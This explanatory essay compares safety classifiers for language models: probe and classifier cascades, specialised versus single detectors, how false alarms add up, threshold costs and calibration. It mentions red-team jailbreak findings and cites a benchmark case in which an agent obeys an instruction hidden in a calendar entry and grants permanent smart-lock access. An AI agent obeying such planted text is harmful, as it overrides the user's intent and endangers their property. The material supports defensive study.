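If each subject needed a filter like the one from February 2025, ten filters would use more than twice as much compute as the model they protect. Cunningham and colleagues eliminated most of this extra compute in Constitutional Classifiers++.

They first replaced the separate checks on requests and answers with the exchange classifier, then built a cascade by putting a smaller classifier in front of it that needed about a third as much compute. The smaller classifier read everything and passed on about 10% of traffic, so it accounted for 77% of the cascade's compute. The whole system needed 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone, although a more efficient version of the exchange classifier would by itself have reduced compute threefold.

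The largest remaining cost was therefore reading every conversation with a second language model. The team avoided it by using a linear probe for the first check. As the main model processes each token, it produces thousands of internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A higher z means that harm is more likely. The probe averages z over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word can't trigger a flag.

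Such a probe is difficult to train because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. Ordinary training would penalize the probe for correctly classifying the opening as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving each token's error a weight that grows exponentially with z. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless then have little effect on training, but confident false alarms still have a large effect. Both the averaging and the weighting improved detection.

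A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

In the finished system, the probe escalates suspicious exchanges to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for these exchanges is 55% of the probe's z plus 45% of the classifier's equivalent value. On recorded attacks, this kind of combination did better than either part alone or two ordinary classifiers combined, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

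| System | Compute compared with the older design | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system uses over 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to the compute used for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

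The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic reports is less impressive than it looks. It compares the new system's 0.05%, measured over a month of live traffic in which the system could not block anything, with the 0.38% from 2025. The 2025 figure came from a detector with different rules and a sample of only 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to about 19 extra refusals and was not statistically significant. On live traffic, a later version of the older design refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The cascade without a probe refused even less than the final system, so the probe's main benefit is that it saves compute.

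Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. Beyond the one high-risk vulnerability, they found no way to make it answer all eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. This is a good result, but paid contests can miss attacks. Experts working outside Anthropic's bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade through substantial effort and automated tools.

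Constitutional Classifiers++ is broader than the 2025 demonstration, since one detector covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But Anthropic built a separate nuclear classifier with the NNSA. A company that prefers separate detectors still has to decide which harms are similar enough to share one.

### What ten detectors would cost

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared several ways to detect requests about biological weapons. One option, between a probe and a separate classifier, reuses almost all of the main model and retrains only its last layer for detection. The costs below are percentages of the cost of running the main model. The figures for the probe and the retrained layer are rough illustrations, because Anthropic keeps the real architecture secret. The last column shows each cost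 multiplied by ten.

| Detector | One detector | Ten detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Large separate classifier | 25% | 250% |
| Small separate classifier | 2% | 20% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | 42.5% |
| Linear probe | 0.1% | 1% |

The retrained layer detected harmful requests about as well as the large separate classifier. The best probes ranked between the small classifier and one with a 9% compute overhead in detection. Ten such probes together would use less compute than one small classifier, and each would detect somewhat more, at least against attacks designed for other filters.

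Most developers would still want a stronger classifier behind each probe, and this changes the calculation. If a probe costs c₁, the classifier behind it costs c₂ and the probe escalates a fraction f of the traffic, then N such detectors cost

N × (c₁ + f × c₂).

Ten probes would each add 0.1% to compute, and each would have its own large classifier that adds 25% on the traffic it reads. If each probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, as in Constitutional Classifiers++, the total would be about 15%, less than the 23.7% that Anthropic's chemical-weapons filter alone added in 2025. The probes account for only one percentage point of the 15%, and the escalated traffic accounts for the rest. If each probe escalated 1% instead, the total would fall to 3.5%. The probes could also share one large classifier, which would read each suspicious exchange once even if several probes had flagged it, but the final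 verdicts would then no longer come from separate detectors.

Text classifiers can also share the work of processing a conversation. *BoRP* (2026) describes a system that judges the quality of chatbot conversations against many criteria. The model processes the conversation once, stores the result and then processes only the text of each criterion. Suppose a conversation has 10,000 tokens and each of ten harm policies has 300. Ten separate runs would process 103,000 tokens, while the shared method would process 13,000. All the categories must use the same weights, so the developer can set separate rules and thresholds for each harm but can't train a separate model for each.

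A bank of ten language models also needs enough memory to keep all ten loaded. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compares probes with the common practice of running a separate guard model before the main one. Peak memory depended mainly on whether the system had to load a second model, and simple probes added very little delay.

### Whether a bank makes users wait

Each added detector uses more compute, but it need not add delay. If ten detectors read a message at the same time, the user waits only for the slowest. A small classifier can also check the request while the main model is reading it. A cascade delays only the exchanges it escalates.

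*Undercurrent* (2026) reports a small test of how much probes slow GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on an ordinary processor. Eight probes running alongside the model slowed it too little to measure. But when the model had to wait for a deliberately slow probe, which took about twice as long per token as the model itself, output speed fell by 53%. A developer can avoid this delay by letting the model run ahead of its detectors, but some harmful text may then reach the user before a detector flags it.

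Alfano and colleagues measured the delay on a much larger model, with 501 billion parameters spread over four AI chips. They released each token only after their cyber probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, total output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When they gave the probe its own chip, total output fell by only 0.6%, but this required a fifth chip, so output per chip fell by about 20%.

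So even a probe with around 350,000 parameters adds noticeable overhead when users have to wait for its result. Several probes could presumably share the extra chip, which would make the overhead per probe much lower, but Alfano and colleagues tested only one.

### How much a cheap detector can decide

A bank of probes is worth using only if the probes are accurate. Alfano and colleagues built a probe that found 93.1% of the harmful passages in long sessions with AI agents. Kimi K3, a large general-purpose model that they asked to apply the same policy, found 72.7%. They had set both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate set. The probe had learned from over a million labelled passages, while Kimi K3 had only the written policy, so the result is better evidence for specialized training than for probes as such. When the researchers used isolated requests instead of long sessions,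 the general-purpose models did better at low false-alarm rates. They also interrupted at most 0.09% of harmless coding sessions, compared with 0.56% for the probe, although they judged each session as a whole while the probe judged every token.

Probes may be weakest at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same subject, which is where separate detectors are supposed to help most. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests probes on 70 pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, on the same topic and in similar wording. Its title describes probes as "risk detectors, not context adjudicators". Cunningham and colleagues had a similar problem in Constitutional Classifiers++, where the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

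A cascade is the obvious remedy, because the probe only has to detect the subject and the signs of risk, and a more capable model can assess the context. Kramár and colleagues used their cyber probe to classify the clearly harmful and clearly harmless cases, and sent the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the gain in accuracy is doubtful, but the saving is clear. Google has used these findings in the probes that now protect Gemini.

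Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. A cascade also doesn't recheck anything the probe misses, so Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold in their earlier cascade low enough to catch the vast majority of recorded attacks.

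## Do specialised detectors catch more?

A detector for chemical weapons or cyberattacks can work well without catching more than a single classifier would. To compare the two designs fairly, researchers have to train both on the same examples and test them on the same cases, and few have done so. The most direct comparison is by Mo and colleagues, who trained several single classifiers and a router with five specialists on the same dataset. The specialists were much better at recognizing misbehaviour by AI agents, but the system as a whole was barely better than a single classifier at telling harmful content from harmless.

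### Why shared training can help or hurt

When one model learns to detect several harms, examples of one harm can improve its detection of another, which researchers call transfer. The examples can also worsen that detection, which is known as task interference or negative transfer.

Both effects come from the way training adjusts the model's weights. Each step reduces the total error over all harms. Let gₖ be the gradient for harm k, which is the direction in which the error on that harm rises fastest, and let η be the size of the step. One step then changes the error on harm i by approximately

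ΔLᵢ ≈ −η (gᵢ·gᵢ + Σₖ≠ᵢ gᵢ·gₖ).

The term gᵢ·gᵢ is the improvement that comes from harm i's own examples. Each cross term gᵢ·gₖ is positive if detecting harms i and k requires similar changes to the weights, and negative if it requires opposite ones. A detector trained only on harm i loses all the cross terms, whether they would help or hurt.

Harms that need different rules are likely to conflict. Mo and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that deletes a user's emails without permission. This breaks the rules for agents, but nothing in the text violates a rule on violence or hate speech. Uneven amounts of data can also cause problems. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025), which reviews the problem for materials science, notes that a task with far more examples can dominate training and leave smaller tasks with little influence on it.

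There is also some evidence of transfer between harms. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports visual signs of harm that remain recognizable across categories of images. Which effect is stronger for text classifiers probably depends on the harms and the size of the model, so developers have to measure it.

### GuardZoo and RouteGuard

Mo and colleagues built their benchmark, GuardZoo, from 32,460 prompts, conversations and agent logs in nine public datasets. They merged the datasets' labels into 15 harm categories, including self-harm, hate speech, copyright violations and agent safety. About half of the items are harmful, and 35% of those belong to more than one category.

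Three language models from different companies labelled every item independently. If all three agreed on whether an item was harmful and on the exact categories, their answer became the label, so nobody would have corrected a mistake that all three made. The models settled 20,133 items this way, and human annotators decided the other 12,327. People therefore chose only 38% of the labels, although the benchmark is described as human-annotated.

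The team held out two of the nine datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation examples, to test on unfamiliar sources. They used 80% of the rest for training and 20%, about 5,160 items, for testing.

In their system, RouteGuard, the router writes a list of domains, such as "agent, cyber", or an empty list if the message seems harmless. The final verdict is the union of the answers from the specialists on that list:

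V(x) = ⋃ Eᵢ(x), for every specialist i that the router selects.

Here x is the message and Eᵢ(x) is the set of categories that specialist i reports. The team made all five specialists by further training copies of Qwen3Guard-0.6B, a classifier with 0.6 billion parameters. The router is a larger or smaller version of the same model. The single classifiers in the comparison learned all 15 categories from the same training data.

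RouteGuard's published list of which specialist handles which category leaves out terrorism and organized crime. This may be a mistake in the paper, but if the system has the same gap, it can never report that category.

### Finding harm and naming it

The table compares RouteGuard with single Qwen3Guard classifiers on the familiar sources. Macro F1 is the plain average of the categories' F1 scores, so child abuse counts as much as hate speech even though it is much rarer. Micro F1 pools all the category labels, which gives common categories more weight. Both scores cover only harmful items, so they exclude false alarms on harmless ones.

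| System | Total parameters | Safe or unsafe (F1) | Categories (macro F1) | Categories (micro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier, 0.6B | 0.6 billion | 89.81% | 62.65% | 69.83% |
| Single classifier, 4B | 4 billion | 91.38% | 69.93% | 71.27% |
| Single classifier, 8B | 8 billion | 91.26% | 70.54% | 71.84% |
| RouteGuard-0.6B | 3.6 billion | 88.67% | 67.76% | 70.58% |
| RouteGuard-4B | 7 billion | 91.45% | 70.24% | 71.88% |
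| RouteGuard-8B | 11 billion | 91.48% | 70.99% | 72.21% |

With a 4B router, RouteGuard beat the single classifier by 0.07 points on the safe-or-unsafe decision. Its accuracy was 89.21% against 89.17%, or about two more correct verdicts in 5,160. The training data mattered far more than the design. The same single classifier had an F1 of only 79.04% before Mo and colleagues trained it on GuardZoo.

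At the smallest size, RouteGuard was worse than the single classifier at detecting harmful messages but clearly better at identifying the type of harm. Much of its weakness in detection comes from the router, which has to recognize every kind of harm, just as a single classifier does. RouteGuard can't catch more harmful messages than its router does. Running every detector on every message would remove this limit, but the experiment didn't test that setup.

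A system with good specialists can also perform badly if its router is poor. When the team connected the same specialists to four conventional routers, micro F1 fell to between 55% and 67%, lower than the score of any of the single classifiers they had trained.

RouteGuard's advantage looks larger on the two unfamiliar sources.

| System | Safe or unsafe (F1) | Categories (macro F1) | Categories (micro F1) |
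|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 46.43% | 20.55% | 34.59% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 36.94% | 19.23% | 23.08% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 65.64% | 24.52% | 44.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.11% | 28.93% | 46.38% |
| RouteGuard-4B | 66.05% | 31.01% | 53.08% |
| RouteGuard-8B | 66.33% | 30.37% | 53.00% |

RouteGuard-4B beat the best single classifier by 6.7 points at naming categories, but it didn't catch more harm. Its F1 for finding harm was almost the same as Llama Guard 3's, while its accuracy was two points higher (86.76% against 84.77%). These figures imply that among the 6,663 test cases, RouteGuard caught about 860 harmful items and Llama Guard 3 caught about 990, but RouteGuard offset this by raising fewer false alarms.

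RouteGuard caught far more than the single Qwen3Guard-4B, which found only about 490, but the specialists are not the only difference between the two systems. RouteGuard's router is also a Qwen3Guard-4B, trained to choose among five broad domains instead of 15 categories, and training on this simpler task may carry over better to new sources. Mo and colleagues could have tested this by scoring the router alone.

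### Which specialists beat the single classifier

The team also compared specialists with single classifiers of the same size within each domain. The scores are macro F1 over the categories in that domain.

| Domain | Specialist, 0.6B | Single, 0.6B | Specialist, 4B | Single, 4B | Specialist, 8B | Single, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.37% | 80.64% | 94.86% | 81.58% | 93.62% | 83.12% |
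| Cybersecurity | 83.68% | 80.62% | 83.33% | 81.39% | 83.66% | 81.37% |
| Physical harm | 78.63% | 73.12% | 80.77% | 78.21% | 80.29% | 78.34% |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.53% | 82.58% | 81.75% | 82.87% | 83.31% | 82.80% |
| Social risks | 70.66% | 68.94% | 70.66% | 73.45% | 71.82% | 74.23% |

Most of the specialists' advantage comes from agent safety. At 4B, the specialists lead by an average of 2.8 points across the five domains, but by only 0.15 points if agent safety is excluded. The single classifier is better at social risks at the two larger sizes, and at non-violent misconduct at the two smaller ones.

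The lead in physical harm shrinks from 5.5 points at 0.6B to 2 points at 8B, which is consistent with small models lacking the capacity to learn conflicting rules. The single classifier also improves on social risks as it grows, while the specialist hardly changes. Larger models may make better use of examples from other domains, but one set of results is not enough to establish that.

The domain scores come from an easier test than the overall results. The small single classifier's domain scores would average at least 69.8% over the 15 categories, but its overall macro F1 was 62.65%. Mo and colleagues may have tested each specialist only on cases from its own domain, which would hide any false alarms it raised on other content.

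Agent safety is unusual because its cases look so different from ordinary chatbot conversations. In one GuardZoo example, an assistant opens a calendar entry, finds an instruction to give someone permanent access to a smart lock, and obeys. The harm lies in the sequence of actions, and hardly any of the wording is suspicious. *UniGuard* reports that classifiers often fail on unfamiliar formats, so the specialised detector's lead may come from its training on agent logs rather than from its focus on one kind of harm.

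*AgentHazard* (2026) shows that existing classifiers handle such cases poorly. It splits harmful computer tasks into steps that each look harmless, then gives classifiers the steps but not the agent's actions. When given all the steps together, Llama Guard 3 8B detected 27% of the tasks, and the three sizes of Qwen3Guard detected between 15% and 17%. The similar results across Qwen3Guard sizes suggest that the problem was the training data rather than the size of the model. Mo and colleagues' specialists all started from Qwen3Guard, so they had a lot of room to improve at detecting harmful agent tasks.

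The single classifiers in GuardZoo learned from the same agent logs, but the logs made up only about a tenth of their training data. Giving the logs more weight might have narrowed the gap without a separate detector.

### Model size, repeated runs and a control

RouteGuard-4B has seven billion parameters, four billion in the router and three billion in the five specialists. The single 8B classifier is therefore a fairer comparison on memory than the 4B one, and it performs almost the same as RouteGuard-4B. RouteGuard-0.6B, with 3.6 billion parameters, does worse than the single 4B classifier on all three measures. RouteGuard compares better on computation, because most ordinary messages are harmless and usually need only the router.

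Mo and colleagues report no repeated training runs or significance tests. Retraining the same model with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples, can move its score by several tenths of a point. Most of RouteGuard's leads on familiar sources are that small. The leads of 10 points or more on agent safety are much harder to explain by chance, especially as they appear at all three model sizes. Chance is harder to rule out on unfamiliar sources than on agent safety, but easier than on familiar sources. RouteGuard's lead there is large, but the single classifiers' scores also vary a great deal, and the 8B version of Qwen3Guard does much worse than the 4B version.

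Other developers have been more careful to account for variation between training runs. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports how much its results varied across three runs. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) has only one run for some of its experiments and treats most of those results as evidence of an effect's direction, not its size.

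RouteGuard might also benefit simply from having five extra models. To check this, the team replaced the specialists with five copies of Qwen3Guard-0.6B, each trained on all the categories with a different random seed, and had a router choose which copies to use. With a 0.6B router, the version that used two copies slightly beat RouteGuard on macro F1. RouteGuard was ahead with a 4B router, which improved the general copies only a little.

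This result supports specialization, but only when the router is good enough. Copies that differ only in their random seed are also a rather weak comparison for RouteGuard, because they have few distinct strengths for even an excellent router to choose between. A single classifier of the same total size is a more demanding test, and RouteGuard does not clearly outperform it.

Developers can also limit interference within one model. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a classifier with 28.7 billion parameters that activates only 3.2 billion of them for each token and gives 14 independent category scores in one pass. Its training also accounts for incomplete labels. If a dataset marks a message as violent but doesn't say whether it is hateful, training mostly ignores the hate score instead of treating the message as non-hateful.

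### What a good average can hide

Machine-learning researchers call it hidden stratification when a good overall score masks poor performance in a particular category. For example, a filter could catch 95% of 10,000 harmful messages but only 20% of the 200 that belong to one category.

| | Harmful messages | Caught | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare category | 200 | 40 | 160 | 20% |
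| All other categories | 9,800 | 9,460 | 340 | 96.5% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |

The rare category accounts for 2% of the harm but 32% of the misses. If a dedicated detector raised recall for that category to 90%, the filter would miss 20 of these messages instead of 160, but overall recall would rise by just 1.4 points. A developer who looked only at overall recall might decide that the new detector was hardly worth adding, which could be a serious mistake if the rare category were biological weapons.

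Averaging over categories can still hide a weak one. With 15 categories, one at 20% and the rest at 96.5%, the average is still 91.4%. The developer has to look at each category separately and needs enough examples of each to measure it. A random sample of 500 harmful messages would contain only about 10 from the rare category.

A set of specialised detectors can have the same problem within a category. A biology detector might catch nearly all requests about bacteria but miss most about toxins. Separate detectors make it natural to report a score for each category, but a developer can also test a single classifier by category.

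### How much detection varies by category

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 24 systems on 100 harmful requests in each of 11 categories. The table gives the overall recall of five systems and each one's recall in its weakest category.

| System | Overall | Weakest category | Recall in that category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 94.9% | Hate speech | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.5% | Hate speech | 64.4% |
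| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 87.6% | Harmful manipulation | 61.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 74.1% | Harmful manipulation | 38.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | Hate speech | 42.2% |

Across the tests of requests and answers, Waibl and colleagues found 30 cases in which a system's recall in one category was at least 20 points below its overall recall. With only 100 examples per category, each figure is uncertain by about nine points, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, but the largest are not.

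Qwen3Guard shows that a single classifier can avoid such gaps. It also flagged none of the 300 harmless requests. However, these results are from its strict mode, which counts content it labels "controversial" as harmful. Without strict mode, it would have caught 82.3% overall.

Some less dangerous categories were harder to detect than the most dangerous ones. Average recall was about 90% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but 66% for a category that covers cheating, plagiarism and spam. The requests in this test were plain and clearly harmful, so the result is only weak evidence about disguised requests for weapons. It does suggest that a separate weapons detector would need to catch more of the disguised or technical requests to be worth adding, because good general classifiers already catch nearly all the plain ones.

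None of this tests whether developers should split a classifier by harm. Waibl and colleagues compare general-purpose language models with "specialized" systems, but by "specialized" they mean built for moderation, and most of those systems cover many harms. The best systems of both types caught about the same share of harmful content.

*GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found even larger differences. The researchers turned more than 150 policies from companies, regulators and professional bodies into over 400 risk categories, then tested 19 classifiers on more than 100,000 generated examples. On Instagram's rules, the average F1 was 71.5% for hate speech and 27.3% for identity misrepresentation. Llama Guard 4 scored 83.5% on cybersecurity but 5.3% on risks drawn from the EU's AI Act. Many developers had not designed their classifiers to cover such rules, so a low score can reflect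 different risk categories as much as poor detection.

Results on the same benchmark hint at interference. From the first Llama Guard to the fourth, average F1 on Instagram's rules rose from 29.4% to 60.5%, with big gains on misinformation and cybersecurity, but F1 on hate speech fell from 77.7% in version 3 to 73.4% in version 4. Kang and colleagues warn that detection of common harms may be getting worse as developers add new ones. But the versions also differ in their underlying models and training data, and any of these changes could have caused the drop.

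A narrow detector can do very badly even on its own subject. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested MetaHateBERT, which detects only hate speech. It caught 20% of the hateful prompts, while a general Qwen classifier caught 89%. This shows that a narrow subject can't make up for a weak model or unsuitable training data. It doesn't show that general training is better, because the Qwen model is also about 36 times larger.

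*EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which presents a classifier for finance, medicine and law, is better evidence on how to fix a weak category. In these fields, technical terms can disguise harmful requests. In finance, for instance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, and someone asking how to obscure one may be trying to mislead investors. The team collected 2,646 such terms and had GPT-4o write harmful requests around them. They then trained one model with seven billion parameters on these requests and general safety data, and repeated the training without some of the data.

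| Training data | General tests, prompts (F1) | Specialist test, prompts (F1) | Specialist test, answers (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 85.7% | 93.3% | 92.7% |
| Without finance, medicine and law | 85.1% | 85.3% | 92.0% |
| Without general human-written examples | 81.3% | 93.4% | 92.3% |

Adding specialist examples to the training data raised F1 on specialist prompts by 8 points without lowering scores on the general tests. The general human-written examples made no real difference to the specialist scores. The model learned both subjects, with no sign of interference and little sign of transfer between them. The gain may be smaller on real requests, because the test prompts came from the same process as the training data and experts checked only the financial ones.

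If a developer's single classifier misses financial fraud, adding good examples of fraud is a sensible first step and requires no new detector. A separate classifier for each field might have done better still, but Choi and colleagues did not train any.

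## How false alarms add up and where to set thresholds

Adding a fraud detector catches more fraud but also adds false alarms. If any detector can block a message by itself, a harmless message gets through only when none of them flags it. The total false-positive rate therefore depends on how many detectors there are, how strict each one is, and how often they wrongly flag the same messages.

### When any detector can block

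Suppose a bank has n detectors and each flags a share a of harmless messages. The total rate can't be lower than a, which happens when all the detectors flag the same messages. It can't be higher than n × a, which happens when no two ever flag the same one. If their errors are independent, the total is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

The table gives the result for fourteen detectors with a false-positive rate of 0.1% each. The last column shows how strict each detector has to be to keep the total at 0.1%.

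| Overlap of false alarms | Total rate | Flagged per million harmless messages | Rate needed from each detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Independent errors | 1.39% | about 13,900 | 0.00715% |
| None | 1.4% | 14,000 | 0.00714% |

Even if detectors err independently, their false alarm rates nearly add up, because at such low rates two detectors rarely flag the same harmless message. Only heavy overlap brings the total down much, and detectors for different subjects probably don't overlap much. A biology detector makes most of its mistakes on biology questions, which a self-harm detector is unlikely to flag. Overlap can be greater when several detectors have learned the same false cue, such as the foreign script that misled an early version of HaloGuard. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that language models judging the same agent actions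 tend to miss the same cases, so similar detectors may share some false alarms too.

*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) gives an example from payment fraud. Seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of honest traffic, together produced a review rate of 47%. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been 52%.

Stricter thresholds reduce the total number of false alarms but let more harmful messages through. Suppose a detector catches 90% of harmful messages at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless messages and one for harmful ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.00714%, it would catch only about 72%. Such a low rate is also hard to check. To be 95% confident that a detector meets it, a developer would need to test about 42,000 harmless messages and get no false alarms.

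False alarms also add up across categories within a single model. By default, *Iris Content Guard* flags an item if any of its 14 category scores reaches 0.5. In a test that limited false alarms, its developers instead applied one cut-off to the highest of the 14 scores, chosen to flag at most 5% of safe items. This caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful answers. The 5% limit holds however many categories there are, but the shared cut-off gives dangerous categories no priority, and it caught only 61.1% of requests about chemical weapons. The developers suggest that teams set different thresholds for different harms.

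False alarms also add up over time, even with one classifier. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless messages, a user who sends 50 of them has a 4.9% chance of being blocked at least once, assuming the errors are independent. A developer therefore has to decide whether a limit on false alarms applies to messages, conversations or users.

### Weighing missed harm against wrongful blocks

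To choose thresholds for different harms, a developer needs some estimate of what each mistake costs. The simplest case is one where the categories are mutually exclusive, so each message is either harmless or belongs to exactly one of n harm categories. Let

- p₀ be the probability that the message is harmless,
- pₖ be the probability that it belongs to harm category k,
- cₖ be the cost of letting through a message in category k, and
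- b be the cost of blocking a harmless message.

The probabilities add up to 1, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the system passes the message, the expected cost is p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ. If it blocks the message, the expected cost is p₀b. It should therefore block when

p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ > p₀b.

This applies the general principle of choosing the output with the lowest expected loss, given the probabilities. *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification* (Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues, 2012) uses this principle for classifiers with several labels.

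With only one harm category, the rule reduces to a threshold of b / (b + c₁). If a missed harm is as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is 50%. If it is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is just under 1%, and the system blocks many requests that are probably harmless. This is the reasoning behind a safety margin.

The rule requires only the ratios between the harms of different errors, but even these are guesses. Nobody knows how many wrongly refused questions from biologists are as bad as one answer that helps someone misuse a pathogen. The harm of a false alarm, b, also depends on what happens after a flag. If switching to a weaker model does a tenth as much damage as refusing, the threshold for the more serious harm falls from about 1% to about 0.1%.

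### Two ways to get the decision wrong

Suppose a request mentions both laboratory equipment and a way around its access controls. The system gives a probability of 0.35 for biology, 0.30 for cyber and 0.35 for harmless. If separate biology and cyber detectors each block at 0.5, the request passes although it is 65% likely to be harmful. If all mistakes count equally, the cost-weighted rule blocks it because 0.65 is greater than 0.35.

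Lowering the cut-offs doesn't solve this. Consider three requests, again with equal costs.

| Request | Biology | Cyber | Harmless | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Block |
| B | 0.35 | 0 | 0.65 | Pass |
| C | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Pass |

To block A, the developer has to lower the biology cut-off to 0.35, which also blocks B, or the cyber cut-off to 0.30, which also blocks C. No pair of separate cut-offs classifies all three correctly, although the probabilities contain enough information to do so. The error comes from comparing each probability with its own cut-off. A single model with category scores makes the same error if it uses this rule, and a bank of classifiers can avoid it by adding up weighted probabilities.

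The opposite failure affects a classifier that outputs only one probability of harm. Suppose two requests, one about a nerve agent and one about spam, each have a 5% chance of being harmful. Suppose also that a wrongful block and missed spam each do 1 unit of harm, while a missed answer about nerve agents does 100.

| Possible harm | Expected cost of passing | Expected cost of blocking | Right decision |
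|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve agent | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | Block |
| Spam | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | Pass |

The classifier gives both requests a score of 0.05, so any threshold flags both or neither. The combining rule can't distinguish them either, because the classifier discards each request's category before the rule applies.

A developer can avoid this failure and still use a single number. If training counts each harmful example in proportion to its cost, and each harmless one in proportion to b, an ideal classifier's score becomes

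(p₁c₁ + … + pₙcₙ) / (p₁c₁ + … + pₙcₙ + p₀b),

which exceeds 0.5 exactly when the cost-weighted rule says to block. The drawback is that the costs are then built into the weights. To change one, the developer has to retrain the model, and the score still doesn't show the category.

### Whether a score of 0.3 means 30%

The cost-weighted rule needs real probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the messages to which it gives a score of 0.3, about 30% are harmful. Researchers usually measure the gap with the expected calibration error. They sort verdicts into bins by the classifier's confidence and compute

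Σ (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

If a classifier is 95% confident in every verdict but right only 80% of the time, the error is 15 points.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine harm classifiers in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* and found most of them overconfident. Even the best had an average calibration error of 14.4 points on requests and 11.4 on answers. Accurate classifiers could still be poorly calibrated. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9 points.

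Newer classifiers still have this problem. Pham and colleagues found that every public classifier they tested had an error above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar format. Their own classifier, UniGuard, had an average error of about 8 points on the three unfamiliar benchmarks. When they removed the part of its training that penalizes misplaced confidence, the error rose by 19 to 28 points, while F1 hardly changed.

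*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that hides parts of a text and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. The score is the difference between the two results. The classifier's average calibration error was 8.75 points, compared with 13.84 for Qwen3Guard, although Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones.

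Developers can also correct scores after training. In temperature scaling, they divide the raw values behind the probabilities by a constant, and a constant above 1 pulls overconfident scores towards 50%. Another method, contextual calibration, measures which answer a model favours when its input is empty and corrects for that bias. Liu and colleagues found that neither method worked in every case. Contextual calibration cut the first Llama Guard's average error on requests from 28.5 to 25.8 points but raised WildGuard's from 14.4 to 24.1.

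For a single detector, calibration matters less than these numbers suggest. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order in which a safe-or-unsafe classifier ranks messages, so if the developer resets the threshold to give the same false-positive rate, the detector flags the same messages as before. But the scores must still distinguish between messages. In *Iris Content Guard*, the Iris classifier had almost the same F1 on requests as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model (88.8% against 88.5%). When each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. The paper attributes the difference to reasoning models giving nearly everything a score close to 0 or 1, which leaves no good place to set a stricter threshold.

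Calibration becomes essential when a system combines scores from several detectors. Developers often train on far more harmful content than users actually send. The classifier of Lek and colleagues, for instance, turns its score into a probability by assuming that harmful and harmless texts are equally common. Under that assumption a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. OpenAI's 2022 sample, however, contained self-harm content in only 0.04% of prompts. For a self-harm detector with balanced training data, the real odds behind a score of 0.9 would be

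9 × 0.0004 / 0.9996 ≈ 0.0036,

or a probability of about 0.36%. For a detector of hateful threats, which made up 0.017% of prompts, the same score would mean about 0.15%. Adding the two raw scores gives 1.8, which isn't a probability of anything.

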